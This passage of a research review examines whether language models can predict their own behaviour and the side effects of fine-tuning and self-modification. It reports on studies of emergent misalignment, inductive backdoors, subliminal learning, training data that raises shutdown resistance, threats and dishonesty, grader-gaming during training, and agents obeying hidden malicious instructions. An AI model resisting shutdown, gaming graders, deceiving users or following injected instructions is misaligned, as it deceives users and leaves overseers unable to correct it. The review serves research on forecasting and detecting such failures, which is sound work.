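The models' forecasts about themselves were almost worthless when they saw only a description. Seeing the exact questions helped, but forecasts about AI agents in general did just as well with the same questions. The differences within the bottom row are small, and the gap between 0.24 and 0.28 could be due to chance, but they give no sign that a model draws on special knowledge when asked about itself. Using the average measured behaviour of the other models as the prediction, without asking the tested model anything, reached 0.53.

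This would prove little if all models behaved alike, because then a generic description would also be a correct self-description. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of each model's behaviour was its own. Let $r$ be the correlation between a model's rates and the average of the other models, and let $c$ be the highest correlation that a perfect forecaster could achieve given the noise in the measurements. The share that is specific to the model is then roughly

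$$1 - \left(\frac{r}{c}\right)^2$$

If $r$ is 0.6 and $c$ is 0.9, for example, the share is about 0.56. The actual shares ranged from about 0.04 for knowledge of academic subjects, where models find the same things hard, to about 0.97 for following company policy in long customer-service tasks. In some areas, then, there was much about their own behaviour for the models to predict, and they mostly failed to predict it. The long tasks are a harder test, however, because even the exact questions included only the opening situation, so a forecaster had to guess what would happen next.

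The researchers also compared each model's answers with the behaviour of every model. If the answers came from introspection, they should have matched the model's own behaviour much better than that of the other models. The answers had a correlation of 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with that of the others.

Asking models about "you" did change their estimates. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models working from a description estimated rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Part of the reason may be that models answer "would you" with a statement of policy. In Blandfort and Pawar's sycophancy example, Llama-3.3-70B estimated that it would cave in 0 per cent of the time, but it did cave in. They found that in the answers that changed most, a model often said flatly that it would not do something, then estimated a substantial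 rate for a typical assistant.

Models also showed no advantage in using records of their own behaviour. When they saw their measured behaviour under other conditions, their forecasts scored 0.19, but a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 0.28 with the same records. The researchers did not detect any improvement in larger models. On four evaluations, the self-reports of three leading models scored only 0.02 higher than those of the smaller models, though the uncertainty is wide enough that a modest gain is possible.

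After subtracting what the other models' behaviour already predicted, forecasts based on the exact questions still correlated slightly with the model's behaviour (0.12). The remaining correlation could come from self-knowledge or from details in the questions that a simple average ignores. The researchers also could not fully rule out that a model knows its tendencies and conceals them, which would be as bad as not knowing them for anyone who has to rely on the forecast.

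Nisbett and Wilson found a similar pattern in people. Their shoppers seem to have described what makes stockings attractive, and the models seem to describe what AI assistants do, which they could have learned from text about AI assistants.

### Training that moves the target

Models that don't know their own tendencies could perhaps learn them through training. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned each of four models on records of its own behaviour. The tendency they studied was how much more often a model endorses a trait when doing so means answering "yes" rather than "no". Models differ a lot in this tendency, so general knowledge of AI assistants doesn't help much in predicting how a particular model will behave.

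Training made all four models far better at predicting their own behaviour. On 40 categories of question left out of the training, the correlation between forecast and behaviour rose from 0.46 to 0.93 for Llama-3.3-70B, and from −0.17 to 0.72 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. But the training also changed the behaviour being predicted, on average by about 27 percentage points in Llama and by 4 to 12 points in the others.

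Suppose a model abandons correct answers under pressure on 40 per cent of history questions and 10 per cent of mathematics questions. An engineer trains it on records of this behaviour until it reports those figures exactly when asked. The training also happens to make it firmer about history and less firm about mathematics.

| Subject | Old rate | Forecast after training | New rate |
|---|---|---|---|
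| History | 40% | 40% | 15% |
| Mathematics | 10% | 10% | 20% |

The forecast matches the old records exactly. For the current model, it is off by 25 points on history and 10 on mathematics, and it is also wrong about which subject the model is weak in. A user who trusted the forecast would double-check the history answers and accept the mathematics answers unchecked.

The engineer can measure the new rates and train again, but the retraining may change the rates again. If each round shifts the behaviour half as far as the one before, the error on history falls from 25 points to 12.5 and then to about 6. If the shifts don't shrink, the forecast always matches the behaviour from before the latest round of training. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem, and it has the same form as the search for a forecast that remains true after the agent has read it.

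The researchers say that the trained Llama still partly describes its old behaviour, but its forecasts correlated more strongly with its new behaviour (0.93) than with its old (0.74). Their figures support the claim better for Qwen2.5-72B, whose forecasts correlated 0.95 with the behaviour it was trained on and 0.85 with its behaviour afterwards. Training clearly changed the models' behaviour, but it is less clear how often their self-descriptions were out of date.

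Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found conditions in which a model's explanations of its behaviour keep up with changes in that behaviour. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to explain whether removing a hint from a question would change its answer. All the training explanations came from records of the model before training. A penalty during training kept its other behaviour close to the original, but some behaviour still changed. Where the correct explanation differed between the old and new models, the trained model's explanation matched its new behaviour in 79 per cent of cases. The figures were 82 per cent for moral judgements of other people's stories and 63 per cent for refusals. Without the penalty, the model's explanations fitted its old behaviour better.

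In another test, the researchers trained the model on nonsense questions with fixed answers, without any explanations. It could then explain its answers to those questions correctly about 90 per cent of the time. A version that had never seen the questions explained the trained version's answers only at chance level. This is unsurprising, since it had no way to learn the arbitrary answers, but the comparison shows that a model may be able to explain its behaviour after a change without having been able to predict it beforehand.

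### Would this edit change your answer?

The easiest change for a self-modifying agent to make is to edit its own system prompt, so predicting the effect of a prompt change is closer to what it needs. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for surprising behaviour in real conversations and finds its causes by experiment. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a line of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the system renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30. Gemma had apparently inferred what the line did from the variable names.

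The researchers turned thousands of such experiments into training questions about whether a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. They then tested the trained models on a different task, in which half of the edits changed the behaviour. Their reported error rates imply that Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 50 to about 87 per cent for edits that removed the user's stated opinion on a moral question, and from 50 to 65 per cent for edits that removed a cue such as a professor's supposed answer. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B improved less, from 50 to about 56 per cent and from 59 to 72 per cent respectively.

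Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the improvement in self-prediction came from inner access by training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B both on records of themselves and on the same number of records of each other. After training, each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. The improvement apparently came from learning how a particular model behaves from the training data, which an outsider can do too.

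This result seems to conflict with the work of Guo and colleagues, who found signs of a link between a model's explanations and the computation that produces its behaviour. When they swapped activations between two runs of the trained model, the swaps that changed its answer also tended to change its explanation, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the advantage of inner access may be fragile, or may appear only after a model has learned the general pattern, which takes more data when the questions are varied.

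Blandfort and Pawar's hypothesis would explain much of the disagreement. They suggest that when a model processes a prompt, its activations already contain information about its coming answer, so training can connect a report to that information. How often the model gives in across a thousand prompts depends on its weights as a whole and isn't represented in any single run of the network. To test this, they trained Llama-3.3-70B to predict properties of its next answer, and its accuracy rose from 45.8 to 73.6 per cent. Its forecasts of its general tendencies barely improved, with the correlation rising from 0.18 to 0.19.

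On this view, models have some real access to what they are doing now, and training can strengthen it. For what they tend to do, they rely on general knowledge. This view fits most of the evidence, though nobody has tested it directly. It implies that an agent planning to edit itself should give more weight to records of similar models that have made the edit than to its own sense of what it would do. Those records still won't show whatever is peculiar to the agent.

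The tests of prompt edits are also easier than planning a self-modification in one respect, because every question names the behaviour that might change, while the distractible agent had to think of the question on its own. The results were much less consistent when Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain the causes of their behaviour in their own words. These explanations helped weak models predict what an edit would do but misled strong ones, because the explanations confidently named specific causes that were often wrong.

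## Can the side effects of training an AI model be forecast?

When an agent fine-tunes itself, the examples it chooses sometimes change behaviour unrelated to their subject. These side effects resemble the pain in the Doogie mice, and researchers have begun to test whether anyone can predict them by reading the training data.

### Bad code, old birds and business skills

*Emergent Misalignment*, by Jan Betley and colleagues, reported the best-known side effect in February 2025. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, with answers that contained security holes and didn't warn the user about them. The trained model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model almost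 never did. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*, meaning broadly harmful behaviour after training on a narrow flaw. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), they discovered it by accident.

In December 2025, Betley and another group of colleagues described a stranger case in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*. They trained a model to use outdated names for birds. The model learned the names, as expected, but it also behaved as if it were living in the nineteenth century, for example by citing the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. No single bird name is harmful, so a filter for harmful examples would have removed none of them.

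Anthropic had a similar surprise with a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.7, which it trained partly on data about business skills, presumably to make it better at business. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports that this data made the model more dishonest, and that the problem emerged only after release. Anthropic left that part of the training out of the next model, Claude Opus 4.8.

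Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 4.8 (May 2026) gives test results for the model and its predecessor, Opus 4.7. On a test of overconfidence, Opus 4.8 misbehaved a tenth as often as Opus 4.7. But it was worse at running a simulated vending-machine business for a year. Starting from $500, it finished with $2,992 at the highest effort setting, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. When operating a computer without extra safeguards, it also obeyed malicious instructions hidden in text it read in 7.14 per cent of single attempts, up from 0.46 per cent.

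The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, thinks the loss of robustness probably came from removing the training that had caused the dishonesty. If so, undoing one side effect produced another, but this is a guess, since the two models differ in other ways too. The newer model was better at resisting attacks through a web browser, though the testers had developed those attacks against Opus 4.7.

Training on admirable traits can also have unexpected side effects, some harmful and some beneficial. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, cite an experiment in which training models to be warmer led them to flatter users and make substantially more errors. They also cite work in which training on specific good traits improved behaviour across many other tests.

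### Choosing an effect from a list

Ye and colleagues assembled 6,575 small datasets that each increased at least one of eight behaviours in a small language model. The behaviours include resisting shutdown, threatening the user and talking as if in the nineteenth century. Many of the datasets look harmless. One consists of everyday questions and answers, but a model trained on it apologises repeatedly when criticised.

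The researchers then asked 25 machine-learning researchers to predict the effects of 64 of these datasets. Each participant read examples from nine datasets and, for each dataset, chose from the list of eight behaviours. One of the nine displayed its behaviour openly as an attention check, and four participants failed to identify it. The other 21 made 168 predictions about the remaining datasets.

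Ye and colleagues had planned to accept a guess only if it named the behaviour for which they had selected the dataset. After the study they found that many datasets increased several of the eight behaviours, so they accepted any behaviour that the dataset had increased. This made it much easier to guess correctly.

| What counts as correct | Random guessing | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
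| Only the behaviour the dataset was selected for | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |
| Any of the eight behaviours the dataset raises | 50% | 63% | 86% |

The researchers did only a little better than chance under either rule. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because they spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each dataset and those who felt more confident were more often right.

The model's 86 per cent is less impressive than it looks. When the model missed the selected behaviour, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67 per cent of the study's datasets raised. Always giving that answer, without reading anything, would therefore score about 67 per cent under the lenient rule, slightly more than the researchers scored. The lenient rule also counted the model right in 67 per cent of the trials where it missed the selected behaviour (29 of 43 percentage points). The stricter score of 57 per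 cent is better evidence that the model learned something from the data, since random guessing would score 12.5 per cent.

Before fine-tuning, the model often answers questions about shutdown with disclaimers or stock refusals. Ye and colleagues believe that fine-tuning on their datasets makes it more willing to engage with these questions, which may explain why many of the datasets raise "resisting shutdown". If so, part of the increase comes from the model giving fewer disclaimers and refusals rather than from a new wish to survive.

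Some of the effects didn't recur when the researchers trained a model on the same data again. Many were small, and all of them concerned single replies after training on small, artificial datasets. More importantly, Ye and colleagues selected datasets that had side effects and favoured those whose effects were hard to predict. The collection therefore can't show how often ordinary training has a surprising side effect, just as the famous mice can't show how often changes to a brain go wrong. Nor can it show how often a forecaster would wrongly predict side effects from harmless data.

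### A probability for each failure

False alarms matter to a developer deciding whether to use a dataset. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested forecasters on more than 5,000 questions, including cases where nothing went wrong. Each question specifies a model, a dataset and a failure mode, such as deception or sycophancy. The forecaster gives the probability that training will increase that failure significantly, and by more than harmless training tends to.

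To find the correct answers, the researchers fine-tuned 17 models on various datasets and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions for each of 16 failure modes. In one question about sycophancy, a user proposes putting all his savings into high-risk investments. Three of the four possible replies urge caution or balance, and the fourth, misaligned reply congratulates him.

The main measure was how often a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen case in which the failure appeared than to one in which it didn't. Random guessing scores 0.5. Leading language models that only read a sample of the data and gave a probability scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

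Chen and colleagues did better by dividing the task. An AI auditor searches the dataset and reports on any misbehaviour in it, and a second reading turns the report into scores. A statistical formula then combines four numbers:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_0 + w_1\alpha + w_2\gamma + w_3B + w_4b)}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is how often the failure appeared after earlier training runs, $\gamma$ is how coherently the data push towards it, $B$ is how strongly the data push towards misbehaviour in general, and $b$ is how often the model already showed the failure. The researchers fitted the weights $w$ on twelve weaker models. The formula scored 0.80 when they tested it on five stronger models, using datasets that were not part of the fitting.

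On a set of cases in which exactly half the failures appeared, the system was right 69.7 per cent of the time. But only about 22 per cent of the original test cases involved a failure. Suppose a developer asks about 1,000 such cases and the system is right 70 per cent of the time whether or not the failure will appear:

| | Failure appears | No failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System gives a warning | 154 | 234 | 388 |
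| System gives no warning | 66 | 546 | 612 |

Only 40 per cent of the warnings would be correct, and 11 per cent of the cases without a warning would still go wrong. The warnings would help a developer decide what to test first, but they aren't reliable enough to replace the tests.

The system's probabilities were also reasonably accurate. Chen and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the failure appeared and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The system scored 0.134, while always forecasting 22 per cent would score about 0.172. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four numbers, ranked the cases by risk almost as well as the formula, but its probabilities scored 0.206, worse than always forecasting 22 per cent.

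The forecasts were less useful for repairing a dataset. When the researchers used them to remove suspicious examples from real training data, the resulting models usually did better on the multiple-choice questions. But in longer conversations with an automated auditor, it was unclear whether they did better than models trained on the unaltered data. The forecasts may partly predict how a model answers multiple-choice questions rather than how it behaves.

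### What the name of a value leaves out

Liu and colleagues predicted the side effects of training a model to follow a value. They took 66 values from the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave. Using two training methods, they trained separate copies of four base models on 49 of these values, one value per copy. They tested every copy on all 66 values, in situations where two values recommend different actions.

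Suppose a model's actions agree with a value to degree $a$ before training on some other value, and to degree $a'$ afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 1. The size of the side effect is

$$G = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a' \geq a \\[2ex] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a \end{cases}$$

If training for warmth raises agreement with honesty from 0.6 to 0.8, that closes half the remaining gap to 1, so the score is 0.5. If agreement falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the score is −0.5.

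Liu and colleagues asked whether training a model on one value has larger effects on similar values, and compared several ways of measuring similarity. Similarity between written descriptions of two values barely predicted the effect, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity between examples of people or models acting on the values predicted it much better, even with the same kind of text comparison. The best methods compared the base model's internal activations on such examples and reached a correlation of 0.45. No measure of this kind could exceed about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on honesty may affect warmth differently from how training on warmth affects honesty.

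These correlations are easier to interpret as the chance that, of two side effects, the one with the higher similarity is also the larger. If similarity and effect size follow a joint normal distribution, that chance is 52 per cent for a correlation of 0.05, about 65 per cent for 0.45, and 86 per cent for the ceiling of 0.89.

The poor result for descriptions fits the earlier point that a phrase such as "become less distractible" leaves out most of the mechanism that will change. An agent could therefore learn more by writing out several situations where it would behave differently than by thinking harder about the phrase.

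Liu and colleagues also applied their measure to 64 models they had trained on different sets of six values. They inserted replies that violated those values into the models' conversations. Models trained on sets with more similar internal representations tended to return to their values more reliably, with a correlation of 0.43. Similarity between the descriptions had no clear relation to how reliably the models returned.

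### Naming an effect that nobody listed

The tests so far have measured whether forecasters can judge possible effects that somebody else has listed. The researchers in the study by Ye and colleagues chose from eight behaviours, Chen and colleagues named the failure in each question, and Liu and colleagues ranked effects on 66 known values. The distractible agent hadn't thought of grieving colleagues, so it would not have asked any of these forecasters about them.

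Ye and colleagues also ran a version without a list, though only with an AI forecaster. Claude Opus 4.8 read each dataset and suggested four possible side effects, and another model judged whether any matched the selected behaviour. For 19 per cent of the datasets, none of the suggestions matched. Testing four suggestions takes little work, so a forecaster could be valuable even if most of its suggestions are wrong.

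But this task is easier than the agent's. The request for side effects implied that there were some to find, and the judge could give partial credit for a loose match. AI researchers already commonly worry about several of the behaviours, such as resisting shutdown and encouraging self-harm, so a forecaster could find them by going through the usual list. Forecasts might be much worse for an effect that nobody had worried about before.

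An alternative is to predict that something will go wrong without predicting what. Chen and colleagues' score for general misbehaviour, $B$, had a correlation of 0.79 with the number of failure modes that rose after training, and their formula relies almost entirely on it. So although the system gives separate probabilities, it is closer to an estimate of the catch-all. An agent could use it to decide when to look more widely for problems, but not where.

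Chen and colleagues leave unknown failures to future work. They propose withholding some failure modes while fitting the formula, then checking whether it still predicts them. This would be a useful test, but the experimenters would already know about these failures and have written questions to detect them. Many of their datasets also contain visible misbehaviour in a narrow subject. A dataset of old bird names contains none, so a score for misbehaviour would give no warning.

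When forecasting fails, developers can look for surprises during training. Anthropic had an AI system summarise several hundred thousand records of Opus 4.8 in training and rate how surprising or concerning each was. The most notable discovery was that in roughly 0.1 per cent of training episodes, the model had begun to speculate about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task. People who tried the model before release also noticed a behaviour that hardly anyone would put on a list of failure modes: it sometimes told them to go to bed.

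### Why does narrow training spread?

A good theory of why training a model on one behavior changes others could help a forecaster find side effects that no one had listed. Researchers have proposed several theories, and a forecaster would look in different places depending on which one they used.

One is the persona selection model, which Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah set out in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). A language model learns from human writing to imitate many kinds of character, and later training makes it act more like some of them than others. Each training example is in effect evidence about which character is speaking. In a simple version with only a malicious character $M$ and a helpful one $H$, training on data $D$ changes their odds to

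$$\frac{P(M \mid D)}{P(H \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid M)}{P(D \mid H)} \times \frac{P(M)}{P(H)}$$

Suppose the odds that a programmer is malicious start at 1 to 99. If a malicious programmer is 100 times as likely as a helpful one to hide security holes in code, seeing such code raises the odds to 100 to 99, or about even. A helpful programmer would also write insecure code for someone who asked for it to teach a security class, so such examples should barely change the odds. When Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of this kind, the models did not become broadly misaligned. Similarly, old bird names are more likely to come from a nineteenth-century writer than from a modern one.

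Another explanation is that different kinds of harmful training strengthen the same internal pattern, or direction. Anna Soligo and colleagues proposed this in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They found very similar directions in models trained on different kinds of bad advice, and reduced the misalignment by removing the direction.

Li and colleagues argue instead that emergent misalignment is ordinary learning, which spreads to prompts that the model already represents like its training data. They measure how far a prompt $x$ lies from the training data by

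$$d(x) = 1 - \cos\left(h(x), \mu\right)$$

where $h(x)$ is the untrained model's internal activation on the prompt and $\mu$ is its average activation on the training prompts. The cosine is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

| Explanation | What training changes | Where to look for side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Persona selection | Which character the model tends to imitate | Wherever that character would behave differently |
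| Shared direction | A general internal pattern for misbehaviour | Wherever that pattern affects the answer |
| Similarity to the data | Responses to the training prompts and ones like them | On prompts close to the training data |

Li and colleagues tested their account on 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, prompts further from the training data received less harmful answers after training, with an average correlation of −0.73. Before training, distance and harmfulness were almost unrelated. The researchers averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts at similar distances, so predictions for individual prompts would probably be less accurate.

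Their results count strongly against a single shared direction. The directions from training on bad medical and bad financial advice were similar, but the one from insecure code had almost nothing in common with the medical one. Removing the medical direction from a model trained on bad medical advice reduced its misaligned answers from 4.48 to 1.30 per cent, while removing the insecure-code direction instead raised them to 15.28 per cent. When the researchers kept the content of the training data but changed its format, for example from requests for advice to pieces of code, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5 per cent.

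Li and colleagues' case against personas is weaker. They instructed four models that hadn't been trained on insecure code to act evil. Unlike the trained models, these showed no consistent relation between distance and harm, so Li and colleagues conclude that the training doesn't give a model a general evil persona. However, one of the four, Olmo, showed about the same relation when instructed to be evil (−0.66) as after the training (−0.65). A trained model might also adopt a malicious character mainly when a prompt resembles its training data. The results are therefore evidence against a complete change of character, but not against the idea that training makes some characters easier to evoke.

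The two surviving explanations imply that the distractible agent should check different conversations for side effects. Suppose it fine-tunes itself on records of an assistant that completes office tasks without breaking off. If the training selects a persona, the agent should ask what sort of person works like that, then check how it responds to grief in any conversation. If the effects depend on similarity, it should first check conversations that resemble office tasks. Under either account, a colleague who mentions her father's death while asking for help with a form would get a cold reply. A stranger who just wants to talk about a death might get one only under the persona account.

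Neither explanation yet reliably forecasts everything the agent would want to know. Li and colleagues' distance predicts which prompts will show harmful behaviour once researchers have chosen to measure harm. It doesn't predict whether a new dataset will cause harm or a fondness for the telegraph. It also failed to predict the effect of adding random tokens, or text fragments, to the end of a question, which could change the harmfulness score by more than 50 points out of 100. The researchers predicted those changes better with a fitted direction, but they needed scores from the trained model to find it, so they couldn't have used it before training.

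Surface features can also mislead researchers about whether a side effect is easy to undo. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to remove emergent misalignment almost immediately. Most of this apparent recovery depended on differences in response length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly.

Whether a forecast appears successful also depends on what researchers measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures eight behaviours separately and compares each with the original model's behaviour. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviours had changed, and a low overall rate could hide a large change in one of them. A forecaster might therefore predict the overall rate correctly and still miss the change that matters to a particular user.

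### Can a model forecast its own retraining?

A model might contain information about how its own weights would respond to training. Chen and colleagues asked each target model to forecast its own failures, and these forecasts scored 0.448, slightly worse than guessing. But the target models were weaker than the other forecasters, so they may have been poor at forecasting in general rather than especially poor at predicting their own failures.

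No published experiment seems to have tested directly whether a model forecasts the effects of its own retraining better than a comparable model does. Such a test could use two models, A and B, and ask each to forecast the effects of the same datasets on both. If $s_{AB}$ is the accuracy of A's forecasts about B, the advantage of self-knowledge is

$$\frac{(s_{AA}+s_{BB})-(s_{AB}+s_{BA})}{2}$$

Suppose model A scores 0.70 when forecasting the effects of its own retraining and 0.68 when forecasting the effects of B's, while model B scores 0.60 on A's retraining and 0.62 on its own. A scores 0.10 higher than B on A's retraining, but most of that gap comes from A being a better forecaster overall. The advantage of self-knowledge is only 0.02, which is how much higher each model scores on itself than on the other. Karvonen and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for prompt edits and found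 no advantage from self-knowledge.

Researchers would also have to check whether training makes the models more alike. After Blandfort and Pawar trained models to predict their own behaviour, the models' self-reports improved on a test of discriminatory decisions. But the training had also made each model more typical, so the average behaviour of other models had become a better predictor of what it would do. Some of the apparent gain in self-knowledge came from this side effect.

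A model's activations contain useful information about how training will affect it. Li and colleagues' distances and Liu and colleagues' best similarity measures both come from activations recorded before the training whose effects they predict. However, a model may be unable to report this information, and an engineer with access to the activations could read it directly. Much of it may also be shared across models. When Liu and colleagues compared how their different models represented the similarities between values, the average correlation was 0.84.

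The side effects of training can still depend on the particular model. In a 2025 experiment on subliminal learning by Alex Cloud and colleagues, a model with a preference for owls generated lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. This generally worked only when both models had started from the same base model. People can't detect the preference by reading the numbers, and a trial on an unrelated model would miss the effect. An agent that generates its own training examples meets the same-base condition, so this kind of transfer can occur.

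Trying the training on a smaller or different model first often helps to forecast other side effects. Ye and colleagues used a small Qwen model to find their datasets, then trained five other models on them, including one eight times as large. Overall, 72 per cent of the datasets raised the selected behaviour in all five. The figure was 84 per cent for datasets whose effects the AI forecasters had predicted correctly, but only 53 per cent for those whose effects every forecaster had got wrong. A trial on another model is therefore less dependable for the side effects that are hardest to predict from the data.

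## What happens when AI systems modify themselves repeatedly?

If an agent edits itself fifty times, the original version chooses only the first edit, and edited versions choose the other forty-nine. Mistakes could grow from one version to the next, or later versions could notice and repair them. Theorists have worked out some conditions under which mistakes grow, and researchers have let language models rewrite their own instructions and code to see what happens.

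### Imperfect choices and imperfect knowledge

Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent that always chooses optimally loses nothing by being able to modify itself. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) uses the same model but makes the agent slightly imperfect. At each step, the agent earns between 0 and 1 unit of utility and discounts later utility by a factor of $\gamma$. Its total discounted utility from any point onwards is therefore at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9.

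Suppose the agent knows everything relevant but doesn't always pick the best action. Its choice at the start is worth at most $\varepsilon$ less than the best choice, counting everything that follows. By step $t$ it may have modified itself many times. Let $\delta$ be the utility that it can then expect to lose, from that step onwards, compared with its original policy. Discounted back to the start, this loss is $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$, which can't be more than $\varepsilon$. Therefore

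$$\delta \leq \min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The first term grows exponentially with time, and the second is everything the agent could have earned.

Tětek and colleagues give an example in which an agent loses almost exactly this much. At every step, the agent can take a good action worth 1 or a bad action worth 0, and it hands over to the next policy in a long chain. If the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the permitted error $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the first 44 policies can choose the good action and all later ones the bad action. Measured from the start, the loss is $0.9^{44} \times 10 \approx 0.097$, which is within the permitted error. Measured from step 45, it is the full 10.

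The results are much better for an agent that always makes the best choice according to what it knows, but whose knowledge is slightly wrong. If its utility function is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, it loses at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. If its probabilities for what it will observe next are wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, it loses at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma} - \frac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}$$

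Neither limit grows with time, and both are the same for an agent that can't modify itself. Such an agent never adopts a policy that looks worse to it, and its knowledge stays nearly right. Tětek and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for an agent that discounts the future too heavily.

The table shows the most each agent can lose from a given step onwards, out of a possible 10.

| Step | Choices wrong by up to 0.1 | Utility function wrong by up to 0.01 | Beliefs wrong by up to 0.01 |
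|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.65 |
| 21 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 1.65 |
| 41 | 6.77 | 0.20 | 1.65 |
| 45 and later | 10 | 0.20 | 1.65 |

Making the first agent's choices more careful helps only briefly, since halving $\varepsilon$ delays its collapse by fewer than seven steps. Raising $\gamma$, which gives the future more weight, helps more. With $\gamma$ at 0.99 and the error still at 1 per cent of the maximum, the agent in the example would behave well for 459 steps.

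These are worst cases. The agent in the example makes its mistakes in the most damaging order possible, and random mistakes would rarely fall in that order. The loss also never exceeds $\varepsilon$ as the agent values it at the start. The loss matters if the designers care about the distant future and made the agent discount it only because planning that far ahead is too hard.

The result is also only partly specific to self-modification. A fixed policy could behave badly from step 45 onwards and look just as good at the start. The fixed agents that Tětek and colleagues use for comparison can't do this because they are nearly optimal in every situation. With self-modification, an agent that meets that standard could replace itself with one that doesn't.

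The distractible agent misjudged what its edit would do, but it is not one of the agents whose beliefs are slightly wrong. Beliefs in this model are about what the agent will observe in the world, not about which policy an edit will give it. To count as slightly wrong, they must also be nearly right in every situation and give every possible observation some probability. An agent that has overlooked a category of effects may be completely wrong about how it will act when someone is upset.

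The distractible agent adopted a policy that was worse by its own standards, so it is more like the agent that chooses imperfectly. Even the growing limit isn't guaranteed to hold for it, because nothing keeps its errors below a known $\varepsilon$. Knowing that it makes mistakes might not help much. Tětek and colleagues point out that the agent in their model would reason about its own errors with the same error-prone faculties.

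### Edits that pay now and spoil later learning

An agent can keep its goals and improve its score with every edit to itself, and still lose its ability to learn. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) calls this the utility-learning tension.

A learner picks a rule from some family of possible rules. If the family is small, a rule that fits many past examples will probably fit new ones too. If the family is large enough to fit any set of past examples, a good fit is no evidence that the rule will keep working. A standard measure of a family's capacity to fit examples is its VC dimension, the largest number of points its rules can label in every possible way.

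In an example from Wang and colleagues, a learner sorts points on a line into two classes using the sign of a polynomial. It can raise the polynomial's degree by one whenever doing so increases its present utility. Suppose its utility is the number of training examples it classifies correctly, and that there are 20 examples with labels chosen by coin toss. Polynomials of degree up to $d$ have a VC dimension of $d+1$, so by degree 19 the learner can classify all 20 correctly. Every edit it made raised its score, but it is still right only half the time on new examples.

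Those examples contained nothing to learn. But if the labels had followed a simple rule with a few errors, a learner using a low-degree polynomial would probably have come close to the rule. The degree-19 learner could also fit the errors, which would make its predictions worse.

Wang and colleagues prove that a general guarantee of learning still holds after self-modification only if there is a limit on the capacity of all the versions that the agent's method of editing itself could produce, taken together. Limiting the capacity of each version isn't enough. Suppose an agent can become any of a million versions, each with one fixed rule. Each version has a VC dimension of zero, but an agent that keeps rewriting itself until it fits the data is in effect choosing among a million rules.

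One proposal is that an agent accept an edit to itself only if the edit improves results on separate validation data by a set margin and keeps the capacity of the agent's new family of rules below a limit that depends on how much data it has. Ignoring constants and smaller terms, the error on new examples can exceed the error on $m$ past examples by about $\sqrt{D/m}$, where $D$ is the family's VC dimension, a measure of its capacity. With 10,000 examples, that is about 3 percentage points when $D$ is 10 and 50 points when $D$ is 2,500.

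The capacity limit is attractive because it doesn't require the agent to list the side effects of an edit, but it protects only the ability to learn. The theorem assumes that the examples come independently from one unchanging source and, for the most part, that the agent changes only one part of itself at a time. An agent that exceeds the limit loses the guarantee that it can learn, but it may still be able to. Large neural networks, for example, can memorise random labels and still often predict well on real data.

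### Six models rewrite their own instructions

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six language models, all since overtaken by newer ones, tools to rewrite their own system prompts. Each run started with an empty prompt. The model drafted a new prompt, held test conversations with a copy of itself that used the draft, and then adopted the draft, dropped it, or declared itself finished. Stroganov instructed the models to make themselves better, to make themselves happier, or to do whatever they liked. Each model had three runs under each instruction, for a total of 54, and most runs were limited to 20 versions.

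| Model | Runs in which it chose to stop (of 9) | Drafts rejected | Test conversations per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 72% | 14.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 68% | 18.4 |
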